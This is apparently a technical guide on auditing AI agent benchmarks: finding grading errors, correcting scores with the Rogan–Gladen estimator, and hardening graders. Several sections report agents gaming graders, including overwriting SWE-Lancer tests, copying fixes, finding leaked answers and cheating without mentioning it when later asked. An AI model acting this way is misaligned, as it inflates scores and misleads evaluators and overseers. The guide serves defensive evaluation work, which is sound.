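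These intervals cover only sampling error, and the choice of reviewer mattered about as much. Of the 104 episodes that everyone labeled, Claude judged that the benchmark had wrongly failed 8 (7.7%), GPT-5.5 and one human group 14 each, and the other human group 21 (20.2%). The models had disagreed on most of these episodes, so reviewers would probably agree more often on an ordinary sample. The reviewers also knew that the benchmark had failed every episode, which could have influenced them in either direction.

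The sample contained no passes, so the audit can't show whether the true success rates are higher or lower than the reported ones. The 15.3% is a share of failures, so calculating the share of correct episodes that the checks reject would require more information about how often agents succeed.

### Altering a reference solution on purpose

An auditor can also test a check by changing a correct solution in ways that have a known effect on its correctness. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) did this for a benchmark of 1,120 tasks on a simulated smartphone with apps for email, chat, shopping and cabs. The benchmark's check, called a verifier, compares the agent's actions with a reference list and ignores actions that only read information. For each action that changes something, it requires an exact match for details such as an email's ID and uses a language model to compare free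 text. It also tests whether the agent acted in an acceptable order and, in some tasks, at the right time.

Froger and colleagues altered the reference actions in ways that they knew would keep the solution correct or spoil it, then tested whether the verdict followed. Take a task in which the agent has to ask several colleagues who will order a cab, and order one itself if nobody has replied after three minutes. The verifier accepts an action up to 5 seconds before the reference time and up to 25 seconds after it. Suitable alterations would include these:

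| Change to the reference solution | Verdict it should get |
|---|---|
| Look at the calendar a second time | pass |
| Message the colleagues in a different order | pass |
| Ask the same question in other words | pass |
| Order the cab after 3 minutes and 15 seconds | pass |
| Order the cab after 1 minute | fail |
| Leave out one colleague | fail |
| Ask the colleagues who is bringing lunch | fail |

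Once the developers have written the alterations, they can rerun all of them after every change to the verifier.

Froger and colleagues point out that such tests catch only behavior the developers anticipated, and that an altered reference may not resemble what an agent really does. Training an agent on an early version of the verifier did expose another weakness. To compare the verifier with real agent behavior, they also labeled 450 real trajectories by hand. The verifier agreed with 98% of the labels. Of the trajectories it passed, 99% were labeled as successes, and it passed 95% of all those labeled as successes.

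Those figures imply that roughly 140 to 150 of the 450 were successes, so the verifier wrongly rejected about seven. It used Llama 3.3 70B to compare texts, and its developers had adjusted their prompts for that model. When they substituted Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 3.7, the verifier passed only 89% of the successes, wrongly rejecting about 16.

The verifier also rejects some useful work by design. It assumes that each task has one correct set of changes, so an agent fails if it sends the right message through the Messages app when the reference used Chats. An agent also fails if it puts a calendar event in the wrong place and then corrects it. The people who labeled the 450 trajectories recorded the verdict the verifier was supposed to give, so the 95% may measure how well the verifier follows its own rules. A user who only wants the message delivered could find the verifier stricter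 than the 95% suggests.

### Repairing a check without loosening it too far

Weakening a check is the simplest way to stop it from rejecting correct work, but it can then accept wrong work. For WebArena's meeting notice, searching for "15th" alone would accept "Dec 15th" and "December 15th", but also "Nov 15th". Converting the date to a standard form before checking it, as WebArena Verified does with month names, avoids both errors.

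Song and colleagues repaired their robot checks by comparing them with the instruction, removing conditions it didn't contain and adding any that the check had missed. They left numerical thresholds alone unless the threshold itself was the defect. They also replaced indirect signals with direct measurements. For example, some checks used the command sent to the robot's gripper to determine whether it had let go of an object, and the repaired versions test whether the gripper is still pressing on the object. If the author does want a condition that the instruction omits, it belongs in the instruction, as in the SWE-Gym repairs.

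Every repair then needs to be tested on correct solutions, which must pass, and wrong ones, which must fail. Song and colleagues confirmed that their repaired checks still accepted 1,233 episodes by scripted experts. They also kept the situations that had revealed all 61 defects, 40 of which were checks accepting work that didn't satisfy the instruction. A repair that made a check too lenient could therefore fail on one of these. On a smaller scale, an auditor can save each correct solution that the old check rejected, along with a version that has one detail wrong.

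The last step is to grade the same episodes with the old and new checks and read every episode whose verdict changed. On RoboDojo, where most of the defects had made checks reject valid work, the repairs raised the scores of all six robot policies by between 0.9 and 9.1 percentage points without changing their order. The effect on a single task could be much larger. In one RoboTwin task, the robot must place a stapler on a mat, and the old check rejected a stapler that was a few degrees off a required angle. With the repaired check, a policy called Evo-1 went from no successes to succeeding in most episodes. Regrading works only if the benchmark saved enough evidence, as WebArena Verified does with its network records.

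### When to repeat the audit

How often developers should repeat an audit depends on what can change. Developers whose tasks use live websites should run the reference solutions before every round of evaluation, because a site can change at any time, as happened with OSWorld's Chrome tasks. Rerunning a solution takes little effort once someone has written it as a script, as WorkArena's developers did.

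A self-hosted site or a stored virtual machine doesn't drift in this way, so the known solutions need rerunning only after a change to the software, the tasks, the check or the program that runs the agents. Dong and colleagues recommend giving tasks, environments and checks a joint version number so that readers can tell which scores are comparable. Replacing a language model that is part of the check also counts as a change, as the drop from 95% to 89% in Gaia2 shows.

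Reviewing failed episodes again takes more work, and the best time to do it is when a stronger or very different agent arrives. In late 2025, Nicholas Carlini ran Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results, using Claude Code instead of the benchmark's own agent software. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the benchmark team's account, reports that the model did far better with Claude Code, "especially after fixing a few grading errors". The team spent three days validating the results before declaring the benchmark solved.

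Grading errors matter more as agents improve. Suppose a check rejects all correct work on 5 of 100 tasks. For an agent that scores 20%, at most 5 of the 80 failures are grading errors, but for an agent that scores 90%, 5 of the 10 failures may be.

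## Finding unfinished work that the check accepts

Developers rarely examine passes as closely as failures, so false positives can stay hidden for longer. An audit of failures, like the one by Dong and colleagues, can't find runs that passed without completing the task. Finding those runs takes separate tests, most of which can be run before any real agent attempts the benchmark.

### Test agents that ought to fail

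The quickest way to find false positives is to run agents that can't have done the task and see what passes. Most of these agents are scripts of a few lines.

| Test agent | What a pass suggests |
|---|---|
| Does nothing | The required state already holds at the start, or the check treats missing evidence as success |
| Lists every possible answer | The check looks for the right answer but doesn't rule out wrong ones |
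| Returns random or default values | An agent can guess the answer |
| Does everything except one requirement | The check doesn't test that requirement |

The do-nothing agent needs several versions, because stopping immediately, sending an empty reply and declaring the task impossible can each pass different tasks. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, recommend running an agent with empty responses on every task and count any score above zero as a flaw. That rule is a little strict for tasks where the agent should change nothing, such as the requests it should refuse, which let a do-nothing agent score 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks. But if a task requires an action, a pass always indicates a fault. Perhaps the reset didn't clear the previous agent's work, or the check crashed and the benchmark recorded the crash as a pass.

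An answer-listing agent might return the name of every customer, or the full text of every page it visits. The useful count is of tasks that it passes and the do-nothing agent fails, since those passes usually come from loose matching.

A guessing agent picks the first option in every menu, enters zero or today's date, and answers yes-or-no questions at random. If a guess passes task $i$ with probability $g_i$, the agent's expected score is the mean of the $g_i$. A benchmark in which half the tasks are yes-or-no questions therefore gives it at least 25%. Repeated attempts make guessing more effective. The chance that at least one of $k$ independent guesses passes is

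$$1-(1-g)^k,$$

so a guess that works one time in five will succeed at least once in eight attempts 83% of the time. Long, arbitrary answers avoid the problem. In Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the answer is a secret string called a flag. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, found that all 14 models it examined had tried to guess a flag at least once, and that none ever succeeded.

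Near-miss solutions take the most work because the auditor has to write them for each task. The auditor lists the requirements in the instruction and, for each one, writes a solution that breaks it and satisfies the rest. For Ana's mugs, the near misses include one mug instead of two, red mugs, delivery to her home, and a correct order plus an unwanted kettle. The before-and-after check rejects all of these. But suppose the shop adds a line to order_lines when the customer confirms the basket, and records the payment in another table. An agent that stops before paying would then pass, and the auditor would have found a condition missing from the check.

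*TestJack* (2026) presents a system of three model-based agents that automates much of this for coding benchmarks. One agent reads the task before seeing any attempt and adds tests for requirements that the existing tests don't cover. Another examines an attempt that passed and writes tests to demonstrate any faults it finds. The third compares the new tests with the instruction and decides which to keep. That last step matters because language models often write defective tests, as the attempted repairs to SWE-bench Verified showed.

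### Suspicious patterns in real results

Results from real agents can help an auditor find checks that accept unfinished work. Zhu and colleagues recommend investigating an agent that succeeds only on difficult tasks. A shortcut may be as easy to take on a task that needs hours of work as on one that needs a minute, so an agent that relies on shortcuts can pass hard tasks and fail easy ones. An auditor can look for this pattern by sorting the tasks by how long they take a person and comparing the pass rates. If agents consistently fail the easy tasks, those tasks may be impossible.

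It is also a warning sign when every agent passes the same task. During trial runs of CVE-Bench, Zhu and colleagues noticed that agents always passed one type of attack, which led them to the server that agents could contact directly. CAISI later found that several models had solved the same few tasks in unintended ways in its own version of that benchmark.

A pass in unusually few steps is also worth checking. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a log-analysis task that takes about eight tool calls to solve honestly. OpenAI's o3 finished it in two, using information it wasn't supposed to have.

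These patterns help an auditor choose which episodes to read. None of them proves that a pass is wrong, because the agent may have found a legitimate way to do the task that its author missed.

### Reading the passes

The auditor should also draw a random sample of passes, stratified in the same way as the sample of failures. Episodes chosen because they looked suspicious need a separate count, because including them would inflate the estimated error rate. As with failures, the reviewer looks for evidence that the agent met each requirement. This would catch errors such as the wrong travel time that WebArena's judge accepted.

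Random samples are good at finding common errors but not rare ones. If 1% of passes are wrong, a random sample of 100 passes has a 37% chance of containing no wrong ones. A sample of about 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one.

Evaluators therefore use language models to screen every transcript. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system in which several models review each transcript separately. Each model receives the original score, the intended solution and a list of the kinds of cheating known on that benchmark, then rates its confidence that cheating occurred from 1 to 10. CAISI counts cases with an average rating of at least 5. People then checked every reported case of successful cheating. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, giving the models the intended solution made them much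 more reliable, especially on hacking challenges, where they had been flagging legitimate solutions.

The agent's own account is a poor substitute for this review. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes hacking tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute asked models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. Models described their attempted cheating as wrong less than half the time. They also often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning, so a reviewer needs to see the agent's actions.

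### Keeping the grader out of the agent's reach

A well-written check is no use if the agent can change it. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software jobs, gave agents read and write access to the file system that held its tests. The tests were password-protected, but Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could still replace them with tests that always passed, and so score 100% without completing any jobs.

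To prevent this, the benchmark has to keep three things away from the agent:

- The grading program. It should run on a different machine, or at least in a separate container, after the agent has stopped. If the two have to share a machine, the operating system's permissions should prevent the agent from changing the grader's files.
- The evidence. A spreadsheet that the agent had to produce is fair evidence of what the spreadsheet contains. A test report or a score stored on the agent's machine is not, because the agent could have written it. If the task is to speed up a program, the grader should time the program itself.
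- The reference answers. These can turn up in unexpected places. CAISI found that agents had discovered a Cybench solution in a configuration file that someone had left accessible by accident.

In Thaman's benchmark, for example, the agent puts its results in one output folder, the only place the grader checks for a submission. The grader runs outside the agent's sandbox and recomputes the expected results from data the agent never saw.

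Unit tests make it harder to separate the agent's code from the grader because the tests have to run that code. SWE-bench restores its original test files before grading, and CAISI found that this defeated every attempt to edit them. But Wang and colleagues classify SWE-bench Verified as poorly isolated, because the submitted code runs in the same environment as the tests and can affect their results. A safer design would run the submitted code in one container and have a grader outside it send inputs and judge the outputs.

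Public benchmarks also have answers on the internet. CAISI now runs its coding evaluations offline and limits internet access in its hacking evaluations to package installation and a list of approved sites. These limits make the tasks less realistic, since programmers normally look things up. CAISI also made the rules explicit in some instructions. For instance, it now tells agents in CVE-Bench that crashing the server without using the specified security flaw counts as a failure. Evaluators still need to enforce such a rule, or it will lower only the scores of the models that obey it.

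### BenchJack's audit of ten benchmarks

Wang and colleagues automated the search for such flaws with BenchJack, a system published in May 2026. It directs a coding agent to study how a benchmark grades its tasks, look for flaws, and build an exploit that gets the highest possible score without doing the tasks. The exploit must run through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to a model during an episode.

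BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks. They fall into eight classes, shown here with the main fixes from Wang and colleagues' checklist:

| Class of flaw | Fix |
|---|---|
| Agent and grader not isolated from each other | Grade outside the agent's container or virtual machine |
| Answers shipped with the test | Keep reference answers and grading criteria out of the agent's files |
| Grader executes text supplied by the agent | Treat the agent's output only as data, and require a fixed format |
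| Agent's text can instruct a model judge | Mark off the agent's text, remove instructions from it, and compare the verdict with rule-based checks |
| Weak string matching | Require exact or nearly exact matches for short answers, and test the matcher on wrong ones |
| Gaps in the evaluation logic | Run a do-nothing agent, and confirm that every validation function actually runs |
| Grader trusts output that the agent can influence | Copy out the agent's work and verify that the grading scripts are unchanged |
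| Excessive permissions | Give the agent only the access that the task requires |

The exploits achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks, and a score below 90% on AgentBench, without solving any tasks. Most flaws affected either a single task or every task. The number of flaws is therefore a poor guide to how vulnerable a benchmark is, since one flaw that affects every task can do more damage than dozens that each affect one.

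Wang and colleagues then had a coding agent patch the benchmarks. The patches stopped nearly all the original exploits, but BenchJack found new ones when it searched again. Patching cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half in only four benchmarks: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. These four already had better isolation or more structured grading. After up to three rounds of patching, BenchJack could exploit fewer than 10% of the tasks in each, and none in WebArena or OSWorld. Where the agent and the grader share an environment, as in SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, the developers would have to redesign the benchmark.

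Even a result of zero means only that BenchJack stopped finding exploits. It searched for ways to pass without doing the task, so an honest attempt that misses one requirement might still pass. Each round of patches also needs testing on known correct solutions.

### Whether agents use these openings

BenchJack's results don't show that any published score was too high. Its coding agent could study the grading code and was told to find exploits, while an ordinary agent is given a task and usually tries to do it. Whether these flaws inflate real scores depends on how often agents exploit them without being told to.

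Thaman measured this for 13 models released in 2024 and 2025 by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The tasks include cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Each can be solved honestly, and the instructions don't mention grading or cheating. A program searched the record of each run for six kinds of exploit, such as tampering with the evaluation or fabricating the results of a skipped step. On the standard tasks, the share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. On harder versions, which required more honest work but offered the same shortcuts, the rate rose for every model, to between 1.2% and 22.3%. A model that behaves well on an easy benchmark therefore may not do so on a difficult one.

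Thaman then hardened the environment with stricter output formats, protected grading files, verification of intermediate steps and less access to other files. Averaged over all models, the exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. Task success was 83.2% before and 82.8% after, a difference that could be due to chance. This is good evidence that hardening an environment in this way needn't make it harder for agents to complete tasks honestly.

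The same figures suggest that the exploits had added little to the models' scores. If most of the runs with exploits had passed only because of them, removing the exploits should have lowered success by several points. However, the grader already ran outside the sandbox and used hidden data, so it could reject fabricated results that a weaker grader might accept. Thaman says the original environment reflects common practice and contains no planted exploits. But its files included decoys, so the rates may not apply exactly to other benchmarks.

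CAISI's evidence comes from evaluations it had run for other purposes. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, distinguish solution contamination, in which the agent finds an answer it shouldn't have, from grader gaming, in which it passes the scoring program without doing the intended task. Contamination led to success in 0.3% of the records for Cybench and 0.1% for SWE-bench Verified. Grader gaming led to success in 0.2% of the records for SWE-bench Verified and 4.8% for CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench. These figures are all lower bounds. CAISI reports that attempts were much more common than successes.

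An average over models can hide a larger effect on one of them. All five cases of grader gaming on SWE-bench Verified came from OpenAI's o4-mini, which attempted 498 tasks once each. These cases made up 0.2% of the five models' records but raised o4-mini's score by 1 percentage point. NIST's *Background* to these findings adds that loopholes make comparisons unfair to models that follow the intent of the instructions.

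Some published scores were wrong by much more. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model with a reported score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. It had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from fixes that were still in the projects' version histories. Its score should have been about 61% if it couldn't have solved any of those tasks without copying. The Terminal-Bench team also corrected its public leaderboard. One company's agent had repeatedly downloaded solutions from the internet, so the team changed the scores for those attempts to zero. It removed another company's agent because the developers themselves had cheated by storing encrypted solutions in it. A model judge now reviews every passing attempt before a result appears on the leaderboard.

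The largest distortion appears in a June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR (2026), an independent evaluator. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. Its estimated time horizon was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding attempts with cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The estimates vary so much partly because few tasks are long enough to measure such a capable model. METR doesn't consider any of the estimates robust.

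The objection that BenchJack's results don't show that scores are inflated is right for much of CAISI's data, where removing the detected cheating would change most scores by a point or less. The objection is much weaker for a capable model on long tasks, or for a leaderboard where nobody reads the passing attempts. Correcting a particular score requires reviewing the passing attempts behind it, because the size of the correction can't be worked out from BenchJack's exploit scores or another model's cheating rate. AISI found that every model it tested attempted to cheat, but it reviews transcripts by hand before publishing results and, to the best of its knowledge, none of its published scores include successful cheating. It warns that this review delays results and may become less effective as models improve.

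## Correcting a reported score for checker errors

Once an audit has estimated how often a check passes failed attempts and how often it fails successful ones, these error rates can be used to estimate the true success rate from the reported pass rate. The correction works well for a single agent when the check's error rates on that agent are known. It is much less reliable for comparing agents, because the same check can have different error rates on different agents.

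### The correction formula

Let $p$ be the true success rate, the share of episodes in which the agent accomplished the task. The false positive rate $\alpha$ is the share of unsuccessful episodes that the check passes, and the false negative rate $\beta$ is the share of successful episodes that it fails. The observed pass rate is then

$$q = p(1-\beta) + (1-p)\alpha.$$

Suppose $p = 0.60$, $\alpha = 0.02$ and $\beta = 0.15$, and the agent attempts 1,000 tasks. It accomplishes 600 of them, and the check passes 510 of those. The check also passes 8 of the 400 unsuccessful episodes. The reported score is 51.8%, about eight points too low.

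Collecting the terms in $p$ gives $q = \alpha + (1-\alpha-\beta)p$, so

$$p = \frac{q-\alpha}{1-\alpha-\beta} = \frac{q-\alpha}{J}.$$

In the example, $(0.518 - 0.02)/0.83 = 0.60$. Epidemiologists call this correction the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) reviews its use in medicine, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges.

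The denominator is Youden's $J$, which measures how well a check separates success from failure and also affects how fast an agent learns from the check. A perfect check has $J = 1$. With $J = 0.83$, an agent whose true success rate rises by 10 points gains 8.3 points on the benchmark. If a check passes successful and unsuccessful episodes equally often, $J$ is 0 and the score can't be corrected, because it is the same whatever the agent's true success rate.

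The formula can also return impossible values. With the same error rates, a reported score of 88% would imply a true success rate of 104%. Edwards and colleagues point out that, sampling error aside, such a result means the assumed error rates can't have produced the observed data. On a coding benchmark, one possible reason is that the agent has seen the reference solutions.

### Which errors matter for strong and weak agents

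False negatives can only affect episodes that succeeded, and false positives only those that didn't. The same check therefore distorts the scores of strong and weak agents differently. With $\alpha = 0.02$ and $\beta = 0.15$:

| True success rate | Points lost to false negatives | Points gained from false positives | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.3 | 2.0 | 3.7% |
| 10% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 10.3% |
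| 60% | 9.0 | 0.8 | 51.8% |
| 90% | 13.5 | 0.2 | 76.7% |
| 100% | 15.0 | 0.0 | 85.0% |

False negatives put a ceiling of $1-\beta$ on the score. Someone unaware of the ceiling could take a score of 85% to mean that 15% of the tasks are still too hard, when the agent has completed all of them. For the weakest agent in the table, false positives nearly double the score, and more than half of its passes are wrong. This matters when a developer wants to know whether an agent can do a difficult kind of task at all.

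The two errors cancel when $p = \alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, which is 11.8% here. Scores are too high below that point and too low above it. Lee and colleagues give the example of a model judge with $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.1$. Its errors cancel at 75%, so it would overrate most agents.

### Wrong failures as a share of what?

It would be a mistake to use the 10.7% of check errors in Dong and colleagues' audit as $\beta$, because that is a share of failed episodes, while $\beta$ is a share of successful ones. If $w$ is the share of failures that are wrong, and no passes are wrong, then

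$$\beta = \frac{w(1-q)}{q + w(1-q)}.$$

With $w = 0.107$, the result depends heavily on the agent's score:

| Reported score | True success rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19.6% | 49% |
| 50% | 55.4% | 10% |
| 90% | 91.1% | 1% |

The check misses about half of the agent's successes in the first row and about one in 85 in the last. Dong and colleagues pooled failures from several agents and five benchmarks, so no single row applies to their result.

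Gan and colleagues use yet another denominator, all 165 tasks in a run. The evaluator wrongly failed 9 to 14 episodes, which would be a false negative rate of 9 to 14% if the agent had actually completed 100 of the tasks.

An auditor who has sampled both the passes and the failures of one agent can skip $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If $v$ is the share of passes that are wrong,

$$p = q(1-v) + (1-q)w.$$

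In the example with 1,000 tasks, 8 of the 518 passes are wrong (1.5%) and so are 90 of the 482 failures (18.7%), which again gives $p = 0.60$. But $v$ and $w$ change with the agent's success rate even if the check behaves in exactly the same way. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ would make 58% of failures wrong. Anyone who wants to reuse the audit for another agent should therefore convert the shares first:

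$$\alpha = \frac{qv}{1-p}, \qquad \beta = \frac{(1-q)w}{p}.$$

### How precise the corrected score is

The corrected score has two sources of uncertainty, the limited number of benchmark episodes and the limited size of the audit. Suppose the benchmark has $n$ episodes, and that a separate audit covered $m_1$ successful and $m_0$ unsuccessful ones. The approximate standard error, which both Edwards and Lee give in equivalent form, is

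$$\frac{1}{J}\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n} + p^2\,\frac{\beta(1-\beta)}{m_1} + (1-p)^2\,\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{m_0}}.$$

With 500 benchmark episodes and 100 audited episodes of each kind, the corrected score in the running example has a 95% interval of about 53% to 67%. The uncorrected score of 51.8% has a narrower interval, 47% to 56%, which doesn't contain the true rate of 60%.

If the audit is small, the corrected score can be too imprecise to be of much use. Edwards and colleagues describe a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In a separate validation study, the test missed 13 of 221 infected people and wrongly flagged 1 of 32 uninfected people. The corrected prevalence estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. If the one wrongly flagged person had tested negative, the estimate would have been 5.7%. An audit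 of a weak agent has the same problem if it includes only a few dozen unsuccessful episodes.

The simple interval is also inaccurate when the audit finds very few errors. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* reports that the original Rogan–Gladen interval is known to perform poorly. Lee and colleagues use an adjusted version that adds one right and one wrong verdict to each audited group, which avoids the zero-width interval that the familiar formula gave for WorkArena. They also suggest first labeling about ten examples of each kind, then using the preliminary error rates to decide where more labels would reduce the uncertainty most. For a strong agent, that usually means labeling more successes.

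### When error rates differ between agents

Suppose a check requires an exact answer, and agent A tends to write full sentences while agent B gives only the requested name. The check might then have a false negative rate of 20% for A and 5% for B, with $\alpha = 0.02$ for both:

| Agent | True success rate | Reported score | Corrected with a shared $\beta$ of 12.5% | Corrected with its own $\beta$ |
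|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 48.8% | 54.7% | 60% |
| B | 55% | 53.2% | 59.8% | 55% |

A is better, but B scores higher. Correcting both scores with the average false negative rate can't change their order, because it subtracts the same number from each and divides by the same $J$. It also widens B's lead from 4.4 to 5.1 points. Restoring the right ranking requires separate error rates for A and B.

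Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme case with model judges. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and applying the same correction to both models widened that gap to 33.0 points (95% interval 19.4 to 49.3). The judge's $J$ was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, and dividing the raw gap by 0.38 gives almost exactly the 33 points. Correcting each model separately brought the estimated gap close to zero, but the interval, −64 to +53 points, was too wide to be useful.

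A database or file check should rarely be as bad as a judge with a $J$ of 0.09. But Fiedler found that a shared correction also caused errors on mathematics questions, where the judges were better and the differences in $J$ could have been due to chance. The two models were practically tied, yet the correction put Gemma 5.7 or 8.9 points behind, depending on the judge. A similar $J$ is therefore not enough to justify sharing a correction, because two agents can have the same $J$ even if the check is too lenient with one and too strict with the other.

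Fiedler's advice to measure the error rates for each model first is safer than reusing existing rates. Lee and colleagues, who are more favorable to reuse, show that the correction stays valid when the share of successes changes, as long as the chance of a wrong verdict depends only on whether the answer is correct. That condition is doubtful for agents, because they differ in how they word answers, which routes they take and which files they leave behind.

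If reviewers are going to label each agent's episodes anyway, they can use the labels more directly. Suppose they label a random 100 episodes and find 62 successes, while the check passed 53 of the same 100. Across all the agent's episodes, the check passed only 51.8%. The sample was probably a little too favorable, so they subtract the 1.2-point difference from 62% and estimate a success rate of 60.8%. PPI++, the method that Fiedler found most reliable, works this way but gives the adjustment less weight when the check is poor. On the biology questions, it correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated the lead at about 14 points, which was too high. It also needs new labels for every agent.

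### Regrading SWE-bench with stronger tests

Researchers can avoid the formula by finding the wrong verdicts and correcting them one by one. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) did this in *UTBoost* for SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version with 300 tasks. They used GPT-4o to write extra tests, then ran these on the reference patch and on agents' patches that had passed the original tests. When an agent's patch and the reference patch gave different results, two of the researchers reviewed the tests and the code.

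They found 26 tasks in Verified and 23 in Lite whose tests were too weak. They also found a fault in the program that reads the test results. When a test's log entry ran over two lines, the program could record a comment such as "Regression for #9362" as the test's name. Fixing this fault changed the recorded list of tests for more than half of the tasks in each version.

| | SWE-bench Lite | SWE-bench Verified |
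|---|---|---|
| Wrong patches exposed by the new tests | 170 | 92 |
| Wrong patches exposed by the corrected log reader | 64 | 79 |
| Wrong patches in total, without double counting | 176 | 169 |
| Leaderboard positions that changed | 18 of 44 | 11 of 45 |

Correcting for the 345 wrong patches lowered scores by an average of 1.3 percentage points on Lite and 0.8 on Verified. These small corrections changed so many positions because the agents' scores were close on the December 2024 leaderboards. Most of the changes on Verified created or broke ties. An agent with a lower score overtook one with a higher score in only two pairs.

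At the top of Verified, regrading lowered Amazon Q Developer Agent's score from 55.0% to 53.6% and devlo's from 54.2% to 53.6%, a tie. The checker had passed seven wrong patches from Amazon's agent and three from devlo. If the regrading found every error, each agent failed 232 tasks, so the false positive rates were 3.0% and 1.3%. The difference of four patches could be chance, but it had determined which agent ranked first.

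Later work suggests that this regrading missed many wrong patches. Yu and colleagues generated stronger tests for *SWE-ABS*, which rejected 83 patches that the leading agent on a more recent leaderboard had been credited for. Its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth. If all 83 rejections are right, the agent failed to resolve 189 tasks, and the original tests had passed its wrong patches on 44% of them. An estimate of $\alpha$ therefore depends on how thoroughly the auditors checked the patches.

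Both projects looked only for wrong passes, so their corrections could only lower scores. OpenAI found overly strict tests in Verified, so a regraded score could still be too low for some agents.

### Scores from different graders

*Surfer 2* reports a score of 69.6% on WebArena for an agent made by H Company. Its grading replaces string matching with a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges on 176 must-include tasks and 45 exact-match tasks, a large part of the benchmark. The developers also corrected 71 tasks, including one whose reference answer was 24 orders when the right number was 21.

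Without the 71 corrections, the agent scored 67.4%, so the corrections raised its score by 2.2 points, or about 18 tasks. But the developers don't report a score with the original string matching, so we can't tell how much the judges contributed. They say 67.4% still beats the previous record, but that comparison holds only if the earlier agent would have scored about the same under their judges.

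The difference could be large. Suppose an agent has a true success rate of 65%, string matching has $\alpha = 0.02$ and $\beta = 0.15$, and the judges have $\alpha = 0.08$ and $\beta = 0.03$. The agent would score 56.0% with string matching and 65.9% with the judges. These error rates are made up, but the developers put the error rate of model-based grading at 5 to 10%.

A majority vote removes only some of these errors. If each judge were wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of five would be wrong less than 1% of the time. But five copies of the same model are likely to be wrong about the same answers, so the improvement is probably much smaller.

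The best way to compare two agents is to grade both sets of saved episodes with the same program. If the older agent's episodes are no longer available, the developers of the new agent can at least grade their own with both programs and publish the two scores. This would show how much the change of program affects the new agent's score, though not the older agent's.

### What to report with a score

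Zhu and colleagues found that eight of the ten benchmarks they assessed didn't acknowledge weaknesses in their design or implementation. None met all of their reporting criteria, which include evidence of how much known flaws affect the results. For an automated check, a useful report would include:

- The version of the grader and the tasks. If the grader includes a model judge, the report should name the exact model, the prompt and the number of votes.
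- The raw score, along with any corrected score and the method of correction.
- The false positive and false negative rates, with intervals and the number of episodes behind each. Dong and colleagues recommend reporting false negative rates, but a reader needs both to correct a score. If the auditors reviewed only failures, the report should state that the false positive rate is unknown.
- Separate error rates for each agent in a comparison, or evidence that they are similar. If the rates are too uncertain to settle the order, the report shouldn't claim a winner.
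- Results for each task template. A template is an instruction with blanks, such as "order [number] [item]", that produces many similar tasks.

Results by template matter because one faulty check can affect every task made from the same template. Suppose a benchmark has 20 tasks, 11 from one template and one from each of nine others. If the check for the large template rejects all correct work, a perfect agent scores 45%. Averaging within each template first, and then across templates, gives 90%. *WebArena Verified* reports averages of this kind with 95% intervals. Both averages are below the true score of 100%, but someone reading a table of results by template would see the zero and inspect the check.

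The intervals should also treat tasks from one template as related. WorkArena's 19,912 instances come from only 33 templates, so they provide much less independent evidence than their number suggests. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI reviews of scientific papers, deals with a similar problem by drawing whole papers at random, with replacement, instead of individual comments. A benchmark's developers could do the same with templates:

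1. Draw as many templates as the benchmark has, allowing repeats, and calculate the pass rate on their tasks.
2. Draw new values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that reflect the uncertainty in the audit.
3. Apply the correction formula.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

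## Deciding when to add a model judge

WebArena's fuzzy match gives a language model one narrow job, comparing an answer with a reference. A model judge can also read the whole trajectory and decide whether the agent did the task. A benchmark's developer usually chooses among these designs:

| Design | Cost | Usual error | Suitable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted check | Hours of work per task, almost nothing per episode | Fails correct work that the author didn't foresee | Records, settings, files, and answers with one correct value |
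| Model judge | Little work per task, one to dozens of model calls per episode | Often passes work that only looks finished, though some judges are too strict | Open-ended tasks, and live websites whose data the developer can't read |
| Script, with a judge consulted only when the script says fail | The script's cost, plus model calls for failed episodes | Passes wrong work that either the script or the judge accepts | Tasks with many valid answers, where the script's passes are reliable |

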